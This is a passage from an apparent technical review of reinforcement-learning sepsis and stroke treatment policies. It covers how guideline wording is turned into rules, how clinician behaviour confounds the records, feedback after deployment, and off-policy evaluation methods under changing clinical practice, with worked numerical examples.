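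Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians. In ICU-Sepsis, even replacing the worst possible policy with the best would reduce mortality by only 66%, from 36.7% to 12.5%. This is a good reason to doubt Yan and colleagues' estimate, though it doesn't refute it, because the two studies model patients differently.

A hospital could use the same method to check a guideline rule. Gross gives the example of asking how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. When the guideline changes, staff could redefine "low" and run the query again without retraining the policy. The answer would still be approximate for real patients, because each state is the average of a cluster, and a cluster with an average MAP of 66 may include patients at 60. COOL-MC handles only policies that depend on the current state alone, so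 a rule about a rising dose could be checked only if the state included earlier doses.

### Translating the vasopressin recommendation

The 2026 panel advises adding vasopressin for adults with septic shock "on escalating doses of norepinephrine". A doctor can act on that advice, but to write it as a rule, a programmer has to decide how large a rise counts as escalating, over what period, and at what dose the rule takes effect. The policy also needs to include vasopressin as a separate action.

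The guideline gives no threshold. Prescott and colleagues report the panellists' median of 0.3 µg/kg/min (interquartile range 0.2 to 0.5) as a description of practice, not as guidance. A programmer who writes 0.3 into a rule is making a local decision and should label it as one.

The hypothetical 70-year-old man's hourly norepinephrine doses are 0.10, 0.16, 0.21, 0.27, 0.33, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.34. The rule starts vasopressin when the dose is at or above the threshold and higher than it was an hour earlier.

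| Threshold (µg/kg/min) | Position among panellists | Vasopressin starts | Norepinephrine dose at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lower quartile | Hour 3 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | Median | Hour 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Upper quartile | Never | Peaks at 0.38 |

All three rules are defensible readings of the same sentence, but the man would get vasopressin under only two of them, and those two would give it at times two hours apart.

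The trial evidence gives some support to the lowest threshold but doesn't settle the choice. In VASST, the only multicentre trial among the nine that the panel pooled, 28-day mortality was 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among patients on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, the figures were 26.5% and 35.7% (p = 0.05). For a 70 kg man, that limit is about 0.21 µg/kg/min, so the 0.2 rule would start vasopressin just below it and the 0.3 rule well above it. Subgroup results are often misleading, so this is a reason to test earlier vasopressin rather than to require it.

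The length of a time step changes the result too. With four-hour windows that record the highest dose, the man's eight readings become two, 0.27 and 0.38. The dose would appear to be rising at the end of hour 8, so the 0.3 rule would trigger vasopressin, although his norepinephrine had already begun to fall.

The wording is also a better basis for a prompt to add vasopressin than for a ban on adding it earlier. The reinforcement-learning model that Prescott and colleagues cite suggested starting at a median of 0.20, so a filter that blocked vasopressin below 0.3 would have rejected at least half of its suggestions. The guideline's advice on adding the drug provides no basis for those rejections.

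A compulsory start at 0.3 would rigidly enforce a conditional recommendation. Prescott and colleagues warn against this and want hospitals to adapt such recommendations to local context. About a quarter of the panellists who use vasopressin wait until 0.5 or higher, and 14.9% of respondents don't add it in this situation, so the rule would conflict with the practice of some of the people who wrote the guideline. It would also apply to patients for whom there are good reasons to hold back, such as poor blood supply to the fingers, which vasopressin may worsen.

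Zhao's argument still holds for treatments that a patient should not receive, where a hard exclusion is safer than a penalty. But adding vasopressin and giving more norepinephrine are both acceptable, so a better design would offer both, present vasopressin as the default above a locally chosen norepinephrine dose, and let the doctor decline it.

A recommendation's strength is only a rough guide to which design to use. The panel's suggestion to use crystalloid without albumin is conditional, but the panel adds in a remark that doctors should avoid albumin in patients with traumatic brain injury. A programmer who made every conditional recommendation optional would miss that exclusion. Even strong recommendations can have exceptions, so doctors still need a way to override a filter based on one.

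## How do clinicians shape the data and the outcomes?

A doctor who overrides a recommendation changes both the patient's treatment and the record from which a later policy may learn. Clinicians also influence the data well before that point by choosing which tests to order, whom to treat and when to stop.

### Which patients doctors test and treat

Clinicians often order a lactate test because they suspect that a patient is getting worse, so the order itself carries information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the accuracy of published models that used full records.

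A model can seem to foresee an illness that a doctor has already noticed. An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares that accuracy to a coin toss. A later version's performance barely changed under a similar test, so the problem differs between models. Yang and colleagues caution that leaving out predictions changes which patients remain, so the drop in AUC doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions.

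A treatment policy trained on such records may have the same weakness. If its input includes a recent lactate result, it learns partly from a doctor's decision to test, so its advice may be worse for a patient no doctor is worried about yet.

Treatment can look harmful because sicker patients get more of it, as Gottesman and colleagues point out for early fluids. Suppose a high vasopressor dose cuts the risk of death by a fifth in every patient, and doctors give it to 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of the others. Patients given the high dose could still die more often than the rest, because a larger share of them were severely ill.

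| Dose | Deaths among the severely ill | Deaths among the less ill | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 of 400 (40%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 168 of 500 (33.6%) |
| Low | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The high dose is better in both groups, yet overall mortality is almost twice as high among patients who received it. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) note in *Trajectory Inspection* that, in sepsis studies, the methods researchers use to justify learned policies have sometimes also produced a high estimated value for a policy that never gives any drug.

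Comparing patients of equal severity removes this error only if the records capture severity. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make treatment decisions for patients from a database, with advice from a learned policy. Eleven wanted further bedside checks, such as an ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to test the response to fluid, and some mentioned how ill a patient looks. If a doctor raises the norepinephrine because a patient looks grey, the records show the dose but often not the reason.

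### When doctors stop life support

Doctors, patients and families also decide when to stop treatment, and this affects which deaths enter the record. Ji and colleagues describe a man who collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. His doctors were able to reduce his vasopressors, but he, his family and the doctors agreed that further aggressive treatment was not in his interests. They changed the goal of treatment to comfort 12 days after his training data ended, and he died soon afterwards. A reward based on 90-day survival counts his death as a failure, although by then nobody was trying to prolong his life.

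Ji and colleagues used a rule to exclude patients who might have been receiving only comfort care. It removes anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended and died within 24 hours of that point. The man with lung cancer died too late for the rule to apply. The rule could also remove a patient who died unexpectedly after doctors stopped vasopressors because he seemed to be recovering, even though a policy ought to learn from such a death.

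A prediction of death can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose doctors judge 100 patients to be beyond recovery and stop life support for all of them, although 10 would have survived with more treatment. The records show 100 deaths, and no analysis of them can identify the 10. A policy trained on these records would learn that such patients always die. Stopping may still have been right for many of them, since some people would refuse months of intensive care for a small chance of survival.

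### Whether treatment helps predict severity

If treatment affects patients and doctors vary it enough, knowing the treatment should help predict how sick a patient will be later. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested this in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, using hourly records of 33,779 patients from two databases. They trained 81 neural networks to predict changes in three severity scores, including SOFA, at 6, 12 and 18 hours. Some networks received both the patient's condition and the later doses of fluid and vasopressor, while others received only the condition or only the doses. For testing, the researchers supplied the true doses, zeros, randomly shuffled doses or the average dose.

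When tested with true doses, networks trained with treatment data performed almost the same as networks trained without it. Prediction errors with true, zero and shuffled doses differed by at most 0.1 standard deviations for SOFA and 0.05 for the other two scores. Only the average dose clearly made predictions worse, probably because patients so rarely receive both treatments constantly.

Park and colleagues then trained networks to predict the doses. These predictions were poor, especially for fluid, so clinicians did vary their treatment in ways that patients' recorded condition didn't explain. Park and colleagues conclude that either this variation was too small to measurably affect outcomes, or unrecorded factors and chance had more influence.

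Treatment may still affect outcomes despite this result. Many doses may work about equally well for a given patient, or, as the researchers acknowledge, their networks may have failed to use the treatment data. The SOFA result supports the second explanation, because the score counts vasopressors, so the doses should have helped predict it. Still, the study is a reason for caution when a policy is estimated to improve survival greatly by adjusting these two treatments, since the estimate may reflect confounding or noise.

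### Having clinicians inspect simulated patients

Clinicians can catch some of these errors by reviewing what is predicted to happen to individual patients under a policy. Ji and colleagues used 20,090 intensive-care admissions to rebuild Komorowski and colleagues' sepsis policy and its model of how patients respond. They looked for two warning signs: aggressive treatments that clinicians had chosen at most 1% of the time in the same state, and predicted outcomes far better than the real ones. For each selected patient, they simulated five courses of treatment under the policy and compared them with the vital signs and clinical notes from the actual stay.

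One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were gently removing fluid. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians had most often given patients in her state 30 mL and no vasopressor. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, which no doctor would consider plausible. The man with lung cancer survived in all five simulations, although the policy recommended nothing that would treat the cancer.

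The researchers then checked whether the oddities were common across simulated stays. In 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% of the real ones. One likely cause was a shortcut in preparing the data. Records stopped after 20 time steps, and the code moved each remaining patient to "survived" or "died", so the model learned that very sick patients' stays might end at any moment.

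The aggressive advice for the surgical patient had a simpler explanation. Only six patients in her state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 died. If the true risk were the same for both treatments, all six would survive about 60% of the time, so the comparison gave almost no reason to prefer the aggressive option.

This method finds errors that don't show up in a single estimate of survival, but it depends on clinicians' sense of what is normal, so a better treatment that doctors rarely use would also look surprising. Ji and colleagues therefore investigate each surprising case across the whole dataset rather than taking it as proof that the policy is wrong.

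### How clinicians respond to advice

A decision-support policy never acts alone. It makes a recommendation r, a clinician decides what to order, and the ward delivers the treatment, perhaps late or at a different dose. The treatment that the clinician orders follows a combined policy:

π_combined(a | s) = Σ over r of π(r | s) · h(a | s, r)

Here h(a | s, r) is the probability that a clinician who sees recommendation r for a patient in state s chooses treatment a. Developers control only the policy π. Even a perfect policy changes nothing if clinicians ignore all its recommendations, and a poor policy may do little harm if they correct its mistakes.

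Several experiments have measured h for sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressors for 16 patients each. Doctors who saw an AI recommendation shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with doctors who saw no advice. Adding an explanation made little difference (85 mL an hour). Seeing what other doctors had prescribed shifted doses by 70 mL an hour, which was not statistically significant.

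Clinicians often accept only part of a recommendation. In the 2023 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, participants chose the same direction as the AI for both fluid and vasopressors in about 42% of decisions when they could see its advice and 33% when they could not. Seven of the 24 participants ignored the advice throughout. Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid and postponing the vasopressor. Three either followed the advice fully or set it aside, depending on how certain they felt, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The researchers had picked cases where the policy differed from usual practice, so agreement would probably be higher in ordinary cases.

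*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors notice dangerous advice. The study put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and received safe advice for four and unsafe advice, such as an extreme dose, for two. Doctors changed their prescriptions after seeing the advice in 46% of the 228 trials. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

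These rates make an override hard to interpret. If 5% of a policy's 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would override about 42 unsafe ones and 276 safe ones, so roughly 87% of overrides would reject safe advice. Real wards are also busier than a simulation without time pressure, and less extreme errors are harder to spot.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the quality of decisions. In the experiment, 228 US critical-care physicians chose treatments for difficult cases, and five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Unaided physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a single recommendation. Always following the recommendation would have produced a top-rated choice only 31.8% of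 the time. The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped. It does show that the policy's own score was a poor guide to how well physicians would choose after seeing its recommendation.

Physicians seem to have used poor recommendations as a starting point. They tended to choose a neighbouring option, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and those choices were top-rated far more often than choices further away. Showing two or three options to consider gave 47.9%, almost the same as no advice. One participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". These results are a practical concern for policies that return a set of acceptable treatments, even when offering a set is medically right.

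The same AI system had looked better than clinicians on average in a retrospective test on 6,928 patients, but its performance was weaker in some kinds of complex case, where doctors may most want help.

### Feedback after a policy enters use

Once clinicians see a policy's advice, their decisions are no longer independent evidence about it. Suppose clinicians agree with a policy in 40% of cases before it enters use, and half of them then start following it every time. Agreement rises to

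0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

If half of the clinicians who still disagree with the policy later followed it, agreement would rise from 70% to 85%, even though no patient's outcome had shown that the policy is right. A hospital that took this rise as professional approval would be counting the policy's influence on clinicians as support for it.

Retraining on the new records can make this worse. In the example, treatments that differ from the policy's advice fall from 60% of decisions to 30%. If each alternative becomes half as common, a treatment that clinicians used in 1.5% of similar cases would fall to 0.75%. An algorithm that excludes treatments used in less than 1% of similar cases would then stop considering it, even though nobody had found it inferior. Reweighting can correct for some changes in how clinicians choose, but only if the records show which decisions the policy influenced.

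If doctors keep following a learned policy that still uses the 2021 blood pressure target for older patients after the guideline changes, the hospital's newest records will mostly reflect the old target. Retraining the policy on those records would then only seem to bring it up to date. Learned policies can also influence the guideline itself, since the 2026 panel cited a study of one.

The outcomes of followed and rejected advice are also hard to compare. If doctors follow a policy for straightforward patients and override it for complicated ones, the patients whose doctors followed it will do better even if the advice has no effect. Zhao adds that users may learn to anticipate a system and that its recommendations may change what they document, so the records can change even when no override is visible.

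### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Feedback can also keep people from discovering that a prediction model is harmful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to treat fewer end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. The hospital uses a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have lower predicted survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

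Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common, and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% (treated) | 60% (treated) |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has withdrawn an effective treatment from the patients it expected to die. Someone monitoring only the AUC would call this a success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases exist in a simple setting with a single yes-or-no patient feature and an earlier practice of treating everyone or no one. In numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effects, they also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

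Another common check is calibration, which tests whether, for example, 40% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% actually survive. In the example it would reveal a change, because only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But a helpful model can also fail this check, because fewer patients die than predicted if its warnings lead doctors to prevent deaths. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no treatment that matters. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) recommends treating calibration error over time as a main measure of clinical risk. This helps detect a change, but someone still has to find out whether it helped or harmed patients.

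A sepsis policy's value estimates are also predictions, and a very low value could persuade doctors that a patient on life support is beyond help. If they then withdraw it, the patient's death will appear to confirm the estimate.

### Remedies and their costs

Better records are the easiest remedy to introduce. A hospital can log each recommendation, the policy version, whether the clinician saw it, what the clinician ordered and what the patient received. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that installing a model at a site doesn't mean its output entered every decision, and that reconstructing a prediction later can't show whether it did. The log should also allow for partial acceptance, since many clinicians follow only part of a recommendation.

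Asking for a reason at each override takes time from patient care, and busy staff may pick the first reason on the menu. Their reasons may also be inaccurate. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how closely they followed the accompanying advice. Even if doctors report their reasons honestly, confounding remains because they still choose when to override.

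Leaving some decisions unassisted gives a comparison that the advice has not directly influenced. In their 2026 experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues withheld advice on one randomly chosen case per physician. A hospital could do the same for a share of its patients, chosen at random rather than by their doctors. The ethical problem is that some patients would miss advice that might help them. If the advice lowered mortality from 30% to 28%, withholding it from 100 patients would lead to two more deaths on average. Withholding harmful advice would save lives, but the hospital doesn't know in advance whether the advice helps or harms. Doctors who have used a policy for months may also still be influenced by it when they decide without its advice.

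A gentler option is to ask doctors for their plan before showing them the policy's advice, as Festor and colleagues did. Every patient can still benefit from the advice, and the hospital learns how it changed each decision. However, this adds a step to urgent care, and the hospital doesn't learn what the outcomes would have been without the advice.

Randomising access to the advice is the strongest way to learn whether it helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some caregivers have access to the model and others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes. For example, a new sepsis guideline came out in March 2026, so a hospital that introduced a model that month couldn't use such a comparison to tell which of the two had changed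 its patients' outcomes.

Such a trial may need to be very large, because advice changes only some decisions. In the 2023 experiment, full agreement with the AI rose by nine percentage points. If advice changed the treatment of only 9% of patients, its effect on average mortality would be 9% of the effect of switching everyone, and detecting it would take roughly 120 times as many patients as a trial that switched everyone. Randomising whole groups of caregivers usually increases the number of patients needed further.

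Ethics committees also need some reason to expect benefit before they allow a test on critically ill patients. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) notes that evidence of likely benefit is typically missing early on, a particular problem in intensive care. Zhao notes that rapid randomisation, which may be acceptable for phone messages, could be unethical for a high-risk treatment. Randomising is easier to justify where the guideline accepts both options, as with liberal and restrictive fluid strategies, because patients in either group would receive care the panel considers reasonable.

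## How can a policy be evaluated when standards change?

The evidence that a learned policy might help patients usually comes from old records. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning. Forty-five relied on historical data alone, two used a simulator and three ran a trial in people. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's results from records of clinicians' past decisions. The estimate depends on how clinicians treated patients at the time, so a guideline change partway through the records can distort it, and a later change can leave it out of date.

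### Reweighting past patients

Komorowski and colleagues evaluated their sepsis policy with weighted importance sampling, and Sun and Tang used a version of it. The method gives more weight to patients whose clinicians treated them as the new policy would have.

Any patient's trajectory has one probability under the new policy, π, and another under the clinicians' behaviour policy, π_b. When we divide the first by the second, the probabilities of the starting state and the transitions cancel, because they don't depend on who chose the treatment. Only the action probabilities remain:

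w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / π_b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × …

Suppose a patient's doctors raised the norepinephrine dose and then withheld fluid. If the policy would raise the dose with probability 0.9 and clinicians do so with probability 0.6, the first ratio is 1.5. If the probabilities for withholding fluid are 0.2 and 0.4, the second ratio is 0.5. The patient's weight is the product of the two ratios, 0.75.

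Weighting each return G in this way recovers the new policy's expected return. With τ for a trajectory and a sum over all possible trajectories,

Σ P_b(τ) · [P_π(τ) / P_b(τ)] · G(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) · G(τ) = J(π)

The simplest estimate is therefore the average of w × G over the recorded patients. It is right on average, but a few enormous weights can dominate it. When Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried unweighted estimators of this kind on sepsis records, the results fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

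V̂ = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This weighted mean always falls within the range of the observed returns, but it has some bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. With only one patient, the weight cancels, so the estimate equals that patient's return, whichever policy is being evaluated.

The derivation assumes coverage, meaning that in each state clinicians sometimes gave every treatment that the policy might give there. It also assumes no hidden confounding, an assumption that *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) considers unlikely to hold in MIMIC-III. In practice, researchers also have to estimate π_b because nobody recorded the clinicians' probabilities, and the errors in these estimates multiply from step to step.

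### Effective sample size

The effective sample size tells a reader how many equally weighted patients would carry the same information:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is 169/103, or about 1.6.

Weights become uneven quickly because they are products. Suppose a policy always picks a single action and clinicians choose the same one half the time. Over 13 decisions, the average stay in the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, only one patient in 8,192 would match throughout. Their own policy did better than that, but of 3,855 test patients an average of just 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action kept only 167 patients. (These are counts of non-zero weights, and the formula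 above can only give the same number or a lower one.)

The remaining patients may also be unrepresentative. In one of the team's comparisons, a policy of never treating anyone appeared to beat every alternative. Its estimate used only patients who received no fluid or vasopressor at any step, and they were less ill to begin with. The effective sample size does not reflect this bias because it measures only noise.

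One common remedy is to "soften" the policy. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes giving the preferred action a probability of 1 − ε and dividing the rest among the other actions. Sun and Tang set ε at 0.1 and spread it according to the clinicians' habits. More patients then count toward the estimate, but the estimate is for a policy that departs from its preferred action up to a tenth of the time.

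Sun and Tang give a reward of 100 for survival and don't discount it during evaluation, so a policy's value can be read as the percentage of patients who survive. The clinicians' value was 94.09. Estimates for the candidate policies were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew, so someone who picked the highest estimate would tend to pick one of the noisiest. Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy.

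On about 2,760 test stays, the one-hour policy scored 95.82 (95% confidence interval 93.47 to 97.90) with an effective sample size of 48. The four-hour policy scored 94.92 (92.53 to 96.73) with an effective sample size of 162. Both intervals include the clinicians' value. The one-hour policy has a smaller effective sample size because shorter steps mean more decisions per patient, and so more factors in each weight.

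### A drug that does nothing

Now suppose practice changes partway through the records. A hospital treats 100 patients in each of two periods. A new guideline leads doctors to prescribe a drug more often in the second period. Survival also improves in that period, but for other reasons, such as better nursing. The drug has no effect.

| | Treated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
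| First period | 20 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Second period | 60 of 100 | 70% | 70% |

Suppose an analyst pools the two periods. Clinicians gave the drug to 80 of the 200 patients, so the probability of treatment is 0.4. To evaluate "always treat", the analyst gives each treated patient a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Ten treated patients survived in the first period and 42 in the second, so the estimated survival is 52/80, or 65%. Actual survival among all 200 patients was 60%. The estimate for "never treat" is 57%, so the drug appears to save about one patient in twelve even though it has no effect.

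The date is a confounder here, since it affects both the chance of treatment and the chance of survival. The analyst can correct for it by using each period's own treatment rate. Treated patients then weigh 1/0.2 = 5 in the first period and 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 in the second:

V̂ = (5 × 10 + 1.67 × 42) / (5 × 20 + 1.67 × 60) = 120/200 = 60%

This matches the clinicians' 60%, as it should. The effective sample size is 200² / (20 × 5² + 60 × 1.67²), which is 60 out of 200. The incorrect pooled estimate looked more reliable because its effective sample size was 80.

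Advice from other fields can lead an analyst into this mistake. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, studied systems such as advertising, where companies often replace one policy with another. They prove that pooled probabilities give an unbiased estimate whose variance is never higher than with each policy's own probabilities. But their proof assumes that the distribution of users and the expected payoff of a given action for a given user stay the same throughout. In the hospital, a patient with the same record was more likely to survive in the second period. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) extends this work and lists healthcare among its uses. It warns that a wrongly specified evaluation could create false confidence in a harmful policy.

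Agarwal and colleagues also found that more data can make an estimate worse. In a small example with two old policies, dropping the data from the one less like the new policy cut the variance from 64.27 to 4.27. Similarly, in the drug example, the second period alone has an effective sample size of 60, so the first period's 100 patients add nothing to it. They also pull the estimate towards a survival rate that no longer applies. For planning next year, it is more useful to know that "always treat" and usual care both now give 70% survival.

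If all clinicians follow a guideline to treat, there may be no untreated patients left for comparison. Suppose clinicians treated 95 of the 100 patients in the second period. The effective sample size for "never treat" would drop to about 19, and nearly all of the evidence about recent untreated patients would come from five people, who probably had some unusual reason for not receiving the drug.

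### Fitted value models and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights. It learns a value function for the policy under test, using the policy's own next action in place of the best one:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Σ over a′ of π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′) ]

The policy's estimated value is the average of Q over patients' starting states and the policy's first actions. This uses every patient and avoids extremely large weights, but the model also produces values for treatments that almost nobody received. Gottesman and colleagues found that a related method, which models patients' responses, can overestimate a policy's value. On their scale, the clinicians' value was about 30 and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50. The model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

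A change in practice biases a fitted model just as it biases pooled weights. A model fitted without the date would estimate that 65% of treated and 57% of untreated patients survive. A model that includes the date could estimate survival at 50% and 70% for the two periods, but it would still have to extrapolate to a third period. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) proposes an estimator for a policy's future value and tests it on synthetic and recommendation data. Any such forecast depends on past patterns continuing, and past records may not indicate what a guideline panel will decide.

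Doubly robust estimators combine a fitted model with weights. For a single decision, Yu and Huang write the estimate for one patient as

V_DR = V̂(s) + w · (r − R̂(s, a))

Here V̂(s) is the model's prediction under the new policy, R̂(s, a) is its prediction for the treatment the patient received, and r is the observed outcome. The second term corrects the model's prediction using its errors. In the drug example, a model without the date predicts 65% for "always treat". With each period's own weights, treated patients do 15 points worse than predicted in the first period and 5 points better in the second. The average correction of −5 points gives the correct answer, 60%. A model that includes the date would also give 60%, even with pooled weights.

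If both parts ignore the date, however, the errors cancel and the estimate stays at 65%. A doubly robust estimate is meant to be protected when either part is right, but an analyst who forgets that practice changed will probably forget it in both. Zhao notes more generally that agreement between estimators is a useful check but doesn't justify the assumptions they share. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that a doubly robust estimate also depends on the effective sample size, so the weights bring back that problem too.

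In practice the estimators often disagree. One of Sun and Tang's policies scored 90.62 with weighted importance sampling and 96.43 with fitted Q-evaluation, so whether it appeared to beat the clinicians' 94.09 depended on the estimator. Fitted Q-evaluation gave much narrower intervals, but their narrowness is not reliable evidence of precision, since for another policy the 95% interval (94.69 to 94.90) excluded the estimate itself (94.38). Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that random policies beat learned ones with some rewards and evaluation methods.

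### A stroke registry cut at a guideline update

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, faced most of these problems at once. The August 2026 study used a Korean stroke registry. Its policies chose among six options for preventing clots, some of which included a statin, and the main outcome was disability after three months. A 2018 update to the national guideline had standardised much of this treatment, so Rhee kept only patients admitted after it, 44,894 of the 129,033 in the registry.

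Importance sampling failed because its effective sample size was 94 patients, or 0.21% of the cohort, even with only two decision points per patient. Rhee treats 10% as the minimum. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the policy's advantage over doctors at 0.0069 (95% confidence interval 0.0001 to 0.014), on a scale where one grade of disability equals 0.167. A weighted doubly robust estimate differed from this by 0.055, eight times the estimated advantage. The learning algorithms' own estimates of their policies' values were even worse, at 5 to 131 times the fitted estimates.

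Rhee then used a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition on admission, and subtracted that prediction from the patient's reward. The advantage fell to 0.0033, with an interval that included zero. Under another reward, which penalised early deterioration, the advantage had seemed solid at 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), but a similar correction reduced it to 0.0025. Rhee's explanation is that the original rewards partly measured how ill patients were at the start.

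That can't be the whole explanation, because a quantity fixed at admission is the same under either policy, so subtracting it doesn't change the true difference between them. Some of the fall may be real, since the corrected reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery, and each reward produced a different policy. The rest must be estimation error. Either way, an advantage that disappears after such an adjustment is too unreliable to act on.

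The choice of dates also mattered. Using the whole registry, Rhee estimated an advantage of 0.0024, about a third of the figure after 2018, though the two intervals overlap. A policy trained on earlier patients matched 65.4% of treatment choices for later ones, and Rhee takes this as confirmation that practice had shifted. But policies trained and tested on the whole registry matched 61.5% or 72.0%, depending on how Rhee divided the stay into steps, so 65.4% is weak evidence of a shift. The better reason for splitting the registry at 2018 is that the guideline changed what doctors prescribed for reasons unrelated to how well each patient would respond.

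### Agreement with clinicians

Researchers can measure how closely a policy agrees with clinicians, which doesn't require estimating outcomes. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses three measures: how often the policy picks the clinician's action, what probability it gives that action, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities and the clinicians'.

All three depend on the date of the records. In the drug example, "always treat" agrees with clinicians 20% of the time in the first period and 60% in the second, though neither the policy nor the drug has changed. After March 2026, updating a policy to use the lower blood pressure range for older patients will make it agree less with old records.

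A related method plots mortality against the gap between the dose a policy recommended and the dose the patient received. If mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, the plot seems to favour the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for their learned policy, a policy that chose at random and one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses, and most of the dose levels a policy could recommend were tiny compared with the largest doses in the data, so the gap mainly reflected how much treatment the patient had received. If a new guideline changes which patients get high doses, the curve will move even if the policy's advice is no better or worse.

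### Splitting the records by date

A more direct test is to train a policy on earlier patients and evaluate it on later ones. Most studies split patients at random, so a policy can learn from patients treated after those it is tested on. Zhao warns that random splits hide changes in clinical practice.

The public databases make it hard to split data by date. To protect privacy, MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount, to between 2100 and 2200. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) points out that a model may therefore be trained on newer practice than it is tested on. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) obtained the true years under a special agreement and tested predictions of death and length of stay. Evaluations that ignored time consistently overestimated how good the predictions were. Neither study tested treatment policies, but a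 policy's estimated value depends on similar models.

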